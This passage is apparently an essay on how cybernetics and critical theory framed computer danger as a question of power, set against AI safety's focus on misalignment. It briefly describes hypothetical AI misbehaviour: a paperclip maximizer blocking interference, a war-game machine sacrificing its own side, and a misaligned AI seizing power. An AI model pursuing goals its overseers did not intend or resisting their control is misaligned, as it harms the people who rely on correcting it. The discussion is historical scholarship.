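# Earlier traditions that treated the danger of computers as a question of power

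## Two kinds of computer danger and the question about founders

Since the 1940s, some writers have warned that computers might act against everyone's wishes, and others that some people might use computers against the rest. AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, took shape between about 2000 and 2014 around the first fear. Several older schools of thought, from the cybernetics of the 1940s to the surveillance studies of the 1980s and 1990s, paid more attention to the people who controlled the machines. One explanation for the difference is that fields inherit their founders' worries. The older schools had different founders, so their history can help test that explanation.

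### One kind of machine, two accounts

Software that tells police officers where to go can illustrate either fear. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities adopted, forecast crime from records of past incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that such a program in effect predicts where someone will record an incident rather than where crime will happen. Officers discover crime only in the places they visit, and the program uses what they find in its next forecast.

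Ensign and colleagues worked out the consequences for one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. Their model is an urn of colored balls, in which each color's share represents the program's current estimate of crime in one neighborhood. Each day the program draws a ball and sends the officer to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime, the program returns the ball with another of the same color; otherwise it returns only the ball it drew. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the next ball added has A's color with probability n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B), so each ball added for A makes the next addition more likely to be A's as well.

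In the model, a neighborhood's share of the patrols should match its share of the crime. For crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the patrols should split about 48 to 52. Instead, the urn drifts until practically every patrol goes to the neighborhood with 11 percent. When the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the program never detects that the neighborhoods are alike. Correcting the program's input data ends this feedback loop, while calls from residents, who report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, only weaken it.

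In this account the program has the wrong target, and nobody at the police department asked for the result. Real cities are more complicated than an urn model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar feedback loops in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Over that period the predictive programs were fairer on average and more accurate than hot-spot policing, though their bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods, the reverse of what earlier work on Oakland had suggested. So the fault is real, but it does not require sophisticated software, and the people it harms vary from city to city.

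A police platform in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs in northwest China, also directs officers' attention, but for a very different purpose. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on everyone in the region, including their electricity use and the movements of their phones and vehicles, and prompts officers to investigate people whose records differ from what the authorities consider normal. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, researchers obtained a copy of the officers' app in early 2018 and hired a security company to reverse engineer it. The app treated much lawful behavior as suspicious, such as avoiding the front door or using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. Many of the behaviors had no clear connection to terrorism, the official reason for the system. Some of the people the platform singled out ended up in political education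 camps.

Chinese police have since added language models to such systems. *The party's AI* (2025), a survey by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that many local police bureaus had announced that they had connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often to predict risks and dispatch officers. One bureau, in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, described a platform that analyzes suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where police should go. ASPI warns that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of these capabilities may be propaganda.

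The two accounts call for different remedies. Better data would fix the patrol program. In Xinjiang, better data would help the authorities find the people they want to detain. Those people need an independent court, or a press that can report what happened to them. But both accounts can apply to the same system. A police chief might be content with heavy patrols in one district, and the Xinjiang platform probably flags many people its operators have no interest in.

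### Misalignment, power and systems that nobody steers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Definitions vary, but according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they all refer to goals or behavior that are "unintended or undesirable from a human perspective". The platform in Xinjiang behaves in ways that are undesirable to its targets but intended by its operators. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or all of humanity, so a machine that obeys a dictator would be aligned. Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* grants that some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising, but argues that forecasts of catastrophe need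 a far stronger kind, in which the agents give much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people.

An agency framing of a machine's danger concerns what the machine itself may do against everyone's wishes, while a power framing concerns what some people can use it to do to others. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early example of the power framing in 1950, when he wrote that machines "helpless by themselves" might be used by a person or a group "to increase their control over the rest of the race" (quoted in Müller 2022, *The History of Digital Ethics*).

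Power concentration is an outcome rather than a way of describing a danger. It means that a few people, firms or states gain lasting control over the rest. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case by three conditions: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. They take their idea of power from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the likelihood of getting one's way despite resistance. A lead in AI technology would meet only the first condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

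Preventing misalignment would not remove this danger and could increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if an AI far more capable than people reliably obeyed a few of them, those few would hold unparalleled power, and that plausibly no human deserves that much trust. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, observes that some of the conditions under which a misaligned AI could seize power would also let the humans in charge of an AI seize it.

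A technical system may also constrain everyone even when nobody steers it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents and so missed harms that require neither. Their example is the European railway network of 1914, which worked as its designers intended and which no one had misused. On one much-debated reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

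*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole of society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because both depend on human work. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, because those that hold back lose ground. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits then has little incentive to represent its citizens. People could lose their influence this way without any person or AI trying to take it from them. This danger is still hard to separate from power concentration, since the paper's authors also expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in favor of further replacement.

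### Four meanings of control

The literature on these dangers uses the word "control" in at least four senses, and an argument that is sound in one sense can fail in another.

Engineers and cyberneticians use "control" to mean regulation by feedback, which uses the measured results of one action to correct the next, as a thermostat does. The patrol program is a feedback system that goes wrong because its measurements depend on where the officers already are.

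When scholars of labor write about control, they mean managers' power to decide how a job gets done and how fast. The Xinjiang app is an example from inside the police force itself. Human Rights Watch found that it assigned tasks to lower-level officials and scored their performance for their superiors.

In surveillance studies, control often means influencing people by watching them. People who expect to be watched and recorded may change their behavior before anyone gives an order. ASPI reports that in 2022 Chinese police tracked down people who had joined protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home never to do it again. Such visits can also deter neighbors from protesting.

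AI safety researchers usually use "control" to mean people's ability to correct an AI system or shut it down. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's "us" could mean everyone or only a few people, and a machine can be under human control in the safety researchers' sense while a few people use it to control everybody else in the other three senses.

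### How AI safety began

Good was a forerunner, but AI safety became an organized field only in this century. Burden et al. date its more formal phase from 2000, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* gathered the field's ideas and brought them to a wide public. The main worry of these years was misalignment, the difficulty of specifying a goal for a machine much cleverer than its makers and the consequences of getting it wrong. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system with the task of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and prevents anyone from interfering, though no one in the example is trying to rule anyone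 else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and adds the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that many definitions still confine the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The field now also has a literature on power concentration, which *PowerBench* (2026) distinguishes from research on AI models' own power-seeking.

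### The claim about founders

Critics object that this emphasis overlooks how people use AI against one another. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* says that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", and ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that the usual Silicon Valley meaning of "AI safety" leaves out abuse by governments. The claim under test goes further and attributes this gap to the field's founders. It holds that AI safety put misalignment first because of who they were, and that a field with other founders would have put other dangers first.

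Several writers come close to this. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, traces the two camps to different academic disciplines and cultures. It also quotes a critic who says elites dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Zwetsloot and Dafoe match kinds of risk to kinds of expert. People who study misuse look to biotechnology and similar fields for lessons, people who study accidents look to machine learning engineers, and structural risks need social scientists and historians, who had been slow to take an interest in AI. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* uses the phrase "a founder effect", geneticists' term for the way a new population keeps the peculiarities of the few individuals who started it, but uses it to help explain the field's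 focus on like-minded elites, not its choice of topics.

These writers do not all mean the same thing by a founder's background. It may refer to demographic origin, training, politics, or employer or patron, and evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others. For example, founders who all trained in decision theory might well think about goals and agents whatever their class or sex.

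Other explanations don't depend on founders. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says the camps differ mainly on a question of fact: alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The essay adds that talk of extinction helps technology companies recruit and attract investment. Both camps also include people with a range of political and demographic identities, which makes it hard to explain the divide by a simple account of its origins. Another version of the essay, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), adds a difference in moral values, which are mainly utilitarian on the alignment side and more concerned with equality and the worst-off on the ethics side. Someone's background, or the arguments they have read, might shape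 both their values and their beliefs about future machines.

The ideal way to test whether AI safety's founders shaped its priorities would be to found the field again with different people and record what they worried about. The older traditions are the nearest substitute, because their founders looked at computers, or at the kind of reasoning computers embody, decades earlier and from other starting points. If they had also worried first about runaway machines, there would be little need to explain AI safety's focus on them by who founded the field, whereas the claim that the founders mattered gains some support if the older traditions put power first.

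Five traditions are candidates. Cybernetics, the study of feedback and communication in machines and living things, took its name from Wiener's 1948 book. That same year, the French Dominican Dominique Dubarle warned of a governing machine, a computer that would predict and steer a population for the state. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, who developed critical theory from the 1930s to the 1960s, blamed much of modern domination on instrumental reason, which is reasoning about efficient means that leaves the ends unexamined. In the 1970s, critics of computerization, among them Joseph Weizenbaum and Rob Kling, argued that computers tend to strengthen whoever already controls an organization, a pattern that came to be called reinforcement politics. Labor scholars studying automation, beginning with Harry Braverman in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), described deskilling,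 the redesign of work so that it requires less knowledge from workers and gives managers more control. Surveillance studies drew on Michel Foucault's 1975 history of the prison and grew into a field in the 1980s and 1990s. Its scholars studied what Roger Clarke in 1988 called dataveillance, the monitoring of people through the records they leave.

One weakness of the comparison is that these five are well known because they wrote about power. A researcher who chooses cases because they show the result in question, a mistake called selection on the outcome, will find the pattern whether or not founders had anything to do with it. Computers also changed. Müller, who works from the idea that technology drives ethics, notes that until the 1970s they were so large and expensive that only big companies, research centers and public bodies used them. Anyone who thought about computers in those years,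 whatever their background, had reason to ask what such organizations would do with them.

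## Cybernetics and the fear of government by machine

Cybernetics began in work for one such organization, the American military. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to design the best possible control system for anti-aircraft guns. A heavy shell might take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, which could fly more than a mile in that time. The gunners had to aim at a place the plane had not yet reached, and the pilot had every reason to avoid it.

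### From guns to governments

Wiener and Bigelow's predictor extended a plane's recent track into the future, using the rule that had made the smallest errors on recorded flights. The usual measure of error was the mean square error, the average of (actual position − predicted position)² over many flights. The method works because aircraft turn slowly and pilots under fire have habits. A computer could collect the flight statistics itself and readjust the predictor as it went along. For that reason Wiener, in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* (1948), called the idea of a learning machine as old as cybernetics.

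A feedback mechanism turned the gun to the predicted position. A motor simply set to turn the gun 30 degrees may fall short on a cold night, when the grease in the mount is stiff. A feedback mechanism measures the gun's actual position, subtracts it from the intended one, and drives the motor until the difference disappears, so nobody has to account for the grease in advance. If the correction is too strong or arrives too late, though, the gun swings past its target, then back past it again, and may never settle.

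The predictor never went into service, but the work changed how Wiener thought about people. His equations treated the enemy pilot as a source of statistics. The man tracking the plane was a feedback mechanism, since he watched and corrected his own error. One theory could therefore cover the gun, the gunner and the pilot, and Wiener named it cybernetics, after the Greek word for a helmsman. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the same word in 1834 for the science of government, though Wiener did not know this.

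The older meaning of cybernetics, as the art of government, soon came back, because a theory of steering also applies to a ministry that compares reports with a plan and sends out corrections. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that knowledge is intertwined with communication and "power with control", but he did not think that feedback had to serve the powerful. The first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) attacked organizations in which all orders come from above and no messages return. A government that receives messages from below can at least find out that it has made a mistake, but those messages can also include police files. Whether people gain from feedback depends on who chooses the target that the system steers toward.

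### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much a regulator can achieve. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take. In the simplest case, a disturbance occurs, the regulator chooses a response, and the two together produce an outcome. Ashby assumed that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

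Suppose that there are 64 possible disturbances and the regulator has 8 responses. However cleverly it chooses, it must spread 8 responses over 64 disturbances, so it has to use at least one response for 8 or more of them. Those 8 disturbances meet the same response, and by Ashby's assumption they produce 8 different outcomes. The regulator can therefore hold the outcomes to no fewer than 8:

outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses = 64 / 8 = 8

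When variety is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, the division becomes a subtraction: 6 − 3 = 3 bits. A regulator with 16 responses could reduce the outcomes to 4, and one would need all 64 responses to reduce them to a single outcome. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety."

A ruler can be the regulator in this calculation. A ruler who has 8 possible orders, and whose subjects can cause 64 kinds of trouble, cannot keep the province in one steady condition. The ruler can gain variety by hiring more officials, collecting more information or buying a computer, or can instead reduce the variety of the ruled. If censorship, permits and fear cut the 64 kinds of trouble to 8, the 8 orders are enough. This second remedy may well be cheaper, and it doesn't require the ruler to understand the people.

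This political reading goes beyond what Ashby proved. His assumption often fails in practice, because many disturbances don't affect anything the government cares about. A ruler who wants only taxes and quiet can ignore most of what people do. The law also gives only a minimum, so a government with enough responses may still choose the wrong ones. And the law applies equally to citizens trying to hold a government in check. They need their own variety, such as newspapers, courts and the ability to organize, which gives an ambitious ruler another reason to take it away.

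### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle had described such a ruler eight years before Ashby's book, in a review of *Cybernetics* that was one of the first articles on computers in the general press. *Cybernetics* appeared on 22 October 1948, and the review ran in *Le Monde* on 28 December. French readers could get the book at once because its Paris publisher had commissioned it and issued it jointly with MIT's press. Almost no working computers existed anywhere, and France had none, but according to Triclot, Dubarle ranked the new machines as probably more important than the atomic bomb. He grouped them with devices that sorted documents, ran postal bank accounts, predicted the paths of aircraft and played chess, because all of them gathered and processed information to reach a decision.

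His argument, which Wiener quoted at length, starts from the fact that people in large numbers behave with some statistical regularity. A machine with figures on production and markets, and a model of average psychology, could estimate how a situation would probably develop. Dubarle then borrowed from game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann had developed to analyze conflicts between players who each try to anticipate the others. He treated politics as such a game with a great many players. A state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player at every level, and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. It would win by playing better, without needing violence, and everyone else would have to choose between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

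Dubarle doubted that anyone could build such a machine soon. It would have to process an enormous amount of information quickly. Worse, the rules of human games are incomplete and change during play, partly because players react to what has just happened. His example was the Gallup Poll, which had forecast the wrong winner of the American presidential election that November.

Dubarle thought only two conditions could make the predictions stable. Either most players are ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, perhaps while finding a way to paralyze their awareness, or they have enough good will to leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. Ashby's law helps to explain both conditions, since the state faces less variety when people can't think of many moves or willingly leave them unused. Dubarle feared the world would have to choose between endless turbulence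 and a giant Leviathan, a world state where deliberate injustice might be the only way to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses".

Dubarle called this a lesson of cold mathematics, but the passage Wiener quoted contains no proof, and the list of conditions looks incomplete. In a constitutional state, informed people often accept decisions they dislike because they can vote the government out later. Their acceptance is a kind of good will, but the privileges it confers are not arbitrary. The idea that the machine would make violence unnecessary also fits badly with the nearest modern example, Xinjiang, where the police collect the data Dubarle imagined and still rely on detention camps.

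Triclot traces part of the vision to how the French were then designing computers. Louis Couffignal, who led the state's project, modeled his machine on an office of human calculators and treated its design as a problem in the scientific organization of work. (The machine had no stored program, and the project failed in 1952.) A French observer in 1948 might easily have seen a computer as a mechanical administrator. Dubarle soon became calmer. In the journal *Esprit* in September 1950, he wrote that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was still time to think about it.

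### Wiener's answer

Wiener called the review "very penetrating" and answered it in his 1950 book. He feared the people who might use Dubarle's machine, and also leaders who might govern without one, through techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear that the machine would rule on its own, because he thought it was much too crude to have even a thousandth of a person's independent purpose.

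He believed that this second possibility had already happened. United States government agencies were applying von Neumann's game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda, and he saw signs that the Russians were doing the same while also considering how quickly their opponents tired. In his view, both sides of the Cold War therefore had a sort of governing machine, made up of policy staffs following a mechanical technique. This stretches Dubarle's idea a long way. If a planning staff counts as a governing machine, so does almost any bureaucracy, and it becomes hard to say what the computer adds.

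Wiener's reassurance about the machines themselves was also provisional. The weakness that "saves us so far", he wrote, was that a machine could not yet account for the vast range of human possibilities. It could dominate only a society whose members no longer differed from one another. This is close to Ashby's point about reducing the variety of the ruled, but Wiener's reassurance depends on how much variety a machine can handle, and in 1950 machines could handle very little.

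In the same chapter, Wiener gave a different warning, drawn from two stories, about machines that do what nobody wants. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a talisman to wish for a sum of money, and a man from the factory brings him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death in an accident there. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and releases an angry djinnee. Wiener compared the paw to a machine that cannot learn and therefore takes its instructions literally, and the djinnee to a machine that can learn, which "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have.

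He had a technical reason for the second comparison. In the 1954 edition he distinguished a constraint, a feature of a machine's behavior that its makers have fixed permanently, from a preference, which is only a statistical tendency and can change. A learning chess machine with the rules of chess built in as constraints can develop new tactics and still play chess. Without those constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

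He then applied both stories to organizations. An army or a corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine of flesh and blood, and it can follow its instructions as literally as one made of steel. A company that pursues profit at the cost of its workers' lives combines the two fears, because it resembles the monkey's paw and also gives its owners power over those workers. But the comparison obscures the fact that some of the people in a corporation can object, leak documents or go on strike.

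### Refusals and a letter to the unions

Wiener began acting on his fear of the powerful before he published any of this. In 1946 a scientist at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of his wartime report for a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his answer in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had learned that such work puts "unlimited powers in the hands of the people" whom a scientist least trusts to use them. He argued that missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get the report from the government anyway and that his protest was a formality. Von Neumann, by contrast, continued to advise the American military.

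*The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, published by Radical Notes, reprints a passage that Wiener added to *Cybernetics* later in 1947. In it he warned that if decent researchers suppressed the new techniques, the field would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. He proposed to inform the public and keep to subjects such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh what cybernetics contributed to the concentration of power. Wiener, who thought power always ended up with the most unscrupulous people, called this "a very slight hope".

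His most practical attempt to change who would benefit came two years later, when a leading industrial corporation asked whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. Wiener's letter to UAW President Walter Reuther (1949) explained to the head of the American auto workers' union what he would have told the company. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and turn the shafts that drove the machinery. Sensors would report the shafts' positions back to the computer, the same kind of feedback used in the anti-aircraft gun. Wiener expected this to lead to a factory without employees. He predicted a crisis within ten to twenty years. If war drew workers into the armed services and industry rushed to replace them, mass unemployment might come within two years.

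Wiener turned the company down, but he expected others to have the same idea. He offered to support the union if it either went into the business itself, helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for labor, or tried to have the ideas suppressed. He warned that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept the conditions of slave labor, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical". Reuther replied with interest and the two men later met, but no union-owned automation industry followed. Wiener's two-year forecast proved wrong. The Korean War began ten months after the letter, and American unemployment fell. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, dated August 1963, Wiener declared that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural. The American unemployment rate that year was a little under 6 percent, and economists disagreed about how much of it machines had caused.

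Many readers know Wiener's politics only from the second edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which is milder. Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a joint biography of Wiener and von Neumann, compared the two editions in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. Wiener had devoted the 1950 book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". He ended it by accusing American military men and "great merchant princes" of copying Soviet propaganda, and the FBI of acting as a political censor. The 1954 preface introduces a more philosophical theme, the influence of statistical physics on modern life, and the ending no longer contains most of the criticism of America.

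Heims connects the change with the climate of 1954, when the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was labeled a security risk in hearings at the height of the anti-Communist campaign. He finds it unsurprising that a publisher would prefer a less political book in that atmosphere. Wiener was about to lecture in India, had several other projects and took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Heims's reconstruction is plausible, but he cites no letter from the publisher. The 1954 edition also kept a good deal of the politics, including Dubarle's text, Wiener's answer to it and the machines of flesh and blood.

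### The checkers program

In 1950 Wiener advised readers not to take Samuel Butler too seriously. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined machines that conquer mankind. Nine years later Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer", and he complained about people who dismissed it. *Science* published the lecture as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener had helped found the view that the danger of machines was a question of power, but in this lecture he put loss of control first.

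Much of Wiener's evidence came from a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. For each legal move, the program scored the resulting position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility, and it chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing to review its past games and adjust the weights so that the scores better separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that such programs "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers.

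That is a broad conclusion to draw from checkers. Samuel could not foresee the program's moves, but the rules of the game, which were constraints in Wiener's own terms, limited it to legal ones, and he could switch it off at any time.

Wiener's argument from speed is stronger, because it doesn't require the machine to be cleverer than anyone. People control machines through feedback, so they need information as well as the ability to act. Wiener compared an operator without information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the brain gets no signals from them about the body's position. Even if operators could eventually understand a machine, it may act so fast that they learn of a mistake only after it has done the damage. Wiener's example was an automatic bottle factory instructed to produce as much as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt, with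 a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before discovering that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In the letter to Reuther, the automatic factory threatened the workers and enriched its owners, but in the article it ruins its owner, and the story has no workers. The article's military example is similar. If a country trains a machine for nuclear war in a war game whose rules for victory leave out something the country values, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener advised people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

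Wiener saw a contradiction in the idea of a perfect mechanical servant. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, but the two do not go together. He supposed that many Romans must have ended up doing what their clever Greek slaves wanted.

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what people put into it, apart from an occasional malfunction. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

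Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, and that talk of genies can make a machine seem more independent than it is. But Wiener's examples don't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions exactly. Samuel also conceded much of what was in dispute when he mentioned subsidiary intentions, because a rule can produce a subsidiary aim that its author never considered. Samuel himself had not chosen the final weights in his program. His reply does support holding people responsible for their machines. If every purpose in a machine comes from a person, a general or a manager cannot blame the machine for what it does.

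In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published the year he died, Wiener brought together his fear of how powerful people would use machines and his fear that machines would follow orders too literally. He described the "gadget worshiper", a powerful man who has always chosen meek subordinates and welcomes the machine because it obeys without objection. The machine also lets him hand over responsibility for a terrible decision, and Wiener thought that an official who started an atomic war would ease his conscience this way. But a machine pursues only the goal it is given. If it is told to win a war game, it will do so even by exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory. The obedience the gadget worshiper wanted therefore destroys him, and probably many others.

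The book also criticized a popular remedy, the failsafe device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. Wiener thought it useful against dangers that engineers already understand, but nearly useless against those nobody has recognized. He would not ride in an automatic car without a handle that let him take over if it headed for a tree. Such a handle gives control to whoever is in the car, so it does not protect a pedestrian whom the driver wants to hit.

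### Cybersyn

Seven years after Wiener's death, Chile's government tried to use cybernetics to distribute power more widely. The socialist president, Salvador Allende, was nationalizing much of the country's industry, and Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, had to find a way to manage it. In 1971 Flores wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant whose theory of organizations relied heavily on Ashby's law. Eden Medina tells the story of the resulting project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

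Beer started from variety, the number of different states a system can be in. A few planners in Santiago could never have enough responses for everything that might go wrong in hundreds of factories. Soviet-style planning dealt with this by reducing the factories' freedom. Beer wanted each factory to handle its own problems, so that only the unsolved ones would reach the planners.

Each day, factories sent a few figures by telex, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absenteeism. A computer in the capital compared them with their usual range to distinguish real changes from ordinary fluctuation. A warning was supposed to go to the factory first, and to the next level only if the factory failed to fix the problem within an agreed time. After another delay, it would go to the level above that. Beer also designed an operations room in Santiago with seven armchairs and wall displays, where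 he hoped workers would one day sit beside ministers.

The project had its greatest practical success in October 1972, when truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike and threatened supplies of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network to find out what each area lacked and to direct the few trucks they still had, and the government survived. Beer's supporters could point out that information from all over the country had let people on the spot solve problems quickly. But the state had also used a communications network to defeat a strike. It matters a great deal politically that the strikers were mostly business owners and that the government had won an election, but the network could have been used in the same way against other strikers or by an unelected government.

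Critics in Britain raised this objection as soon as the press reported the project in early 1973. They thought Beer was building a powerful instrument of central control, whatever he intended. He answered that the system left factories free to act first and sent very little information upward. But these safeguards were design choices, and a later government could have shortened the delays or asked for more data. Herb Grosch, an American computer expert, argued instead in a letter to *New Scientist* that the system could not work with the means available, and said he was glad it couldn't.

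Medina also found that the engineers who chose what to measure in the factories had instructions to involve workers' committees but dealt mostly with managers and technical staff. Workers had little say over the targets, which Cybersyn left others to set. The figures often arrived late. The system monitored production, but factory managers could not correct many of Chile's worst troubles, including inflation, the loss of foreign credit and the hostility of the opposition. General Augusto Pinochet's coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project while the operations room was still a prototype.

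## Critical theory and reason reduced to efficient means

Cybersyn's computer could detect that a factory's output had left its usual range, but people had to decide whether the output was worth producing. The founders of critical theory believed that modern societies had become skilled at such measurement while losing the ability to reason about what was worth producing. They worked at the Institute for Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in 1924 with a Marxist program, and are often called the Frankfurt School. Max Horkheimer, who became its director in 1930, and Theodor Adorno wrote their main works on the subject in exile in the United States in the 1940s, before any company could buy an electronic computer. The size and price of early computers therefore cannot explain their worry about domination, which more likely came from Nazism and American mass production.

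### Means without ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer distinguished subjective from objective reason. Subjective reason, which most later writers call instrumental reason, is the ability to calculate probabilities and so match the right means to a given end. With it, people can defend an end only by showing that the end serves another. Horkheimer found objective reason in Plato, Aristotle, medieval philosophy and German idealism. These philosophers tried to establish the ends themselves, such as the greatest good, from an order they believed existed in the world.

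A planner can calculate which of two roads will save drivers more time. Asked why saving time matters, the planner may mention trade or leisure, but will eventually have no further reason to give. On the subjective view, only a preference remains, and the opposite preference would be no less rational. Horkheimer thought that justice, equality and tolerance had been reduced to preferences of this kind. People still valued them, and constitutions still contained them, but nobody could show that they were truer than their opposites.

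He concluded that if powerful economic groups find it useful to abolish majority rule and have a real chance of success, they would be foolish not to try. He argued that "no objection founded on reason" can stop them, and that only a risk to their own interests could hold them back.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Almost everyone would lose from such a dictatorship, so almost everyone has an instrumental reason to prevent it. Whether they succeed depends more on organization, money and arms than on their theory of reason. Belief in objective ends has not been much protection either, since kings who claimed to rule by divine right also believed in objective ends.

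Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, later applied the term "instrumental reason" to computing. Bostrom's paperclip maker is a pure case of it, because the machine finds excellent means and never examines its goal. But Horkheimer's examples were people and institutions. He thought that once reason stopped judging ends, the conflict between interests would decide which ends were pursued, which in practice favors the strong.

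### From mastering nature to mastering people

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they circulated as a typescript in 1944 and published in 1947, Horkheimer and Adorno explained how reason was reduced to finding efficient means. In their account, people who fear hunger and storms try to control nature, first through myths, which already name and explain things, and later through science. Reliable control requires prediction, so people describe nature by what they can measure and count, and gradually leave out whatever they cannot calculate.

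Controlling nature also requires self-control. For example, a farmer who wants a harvest must work now and eat later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* traces this part of the argument to Sigmund Freud, who held that a self develops by suppressing its drives and that too much suppression makes people ill. Horkheimer added that people who work to preserve themselves lose sight of their purpose in doing so, and come to value even health and happiness for their usefulness.

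The last form of control is over other people. Large undertakings need many workers, and whoever directs them can treat those workers as one more natural resource. Horkheimer and Adorno found all of this in Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus outwits nature, restrains himself and commands the labor of others when he plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He hears the song but cannot act on it, while the rowers hear nothing and keep rowing.

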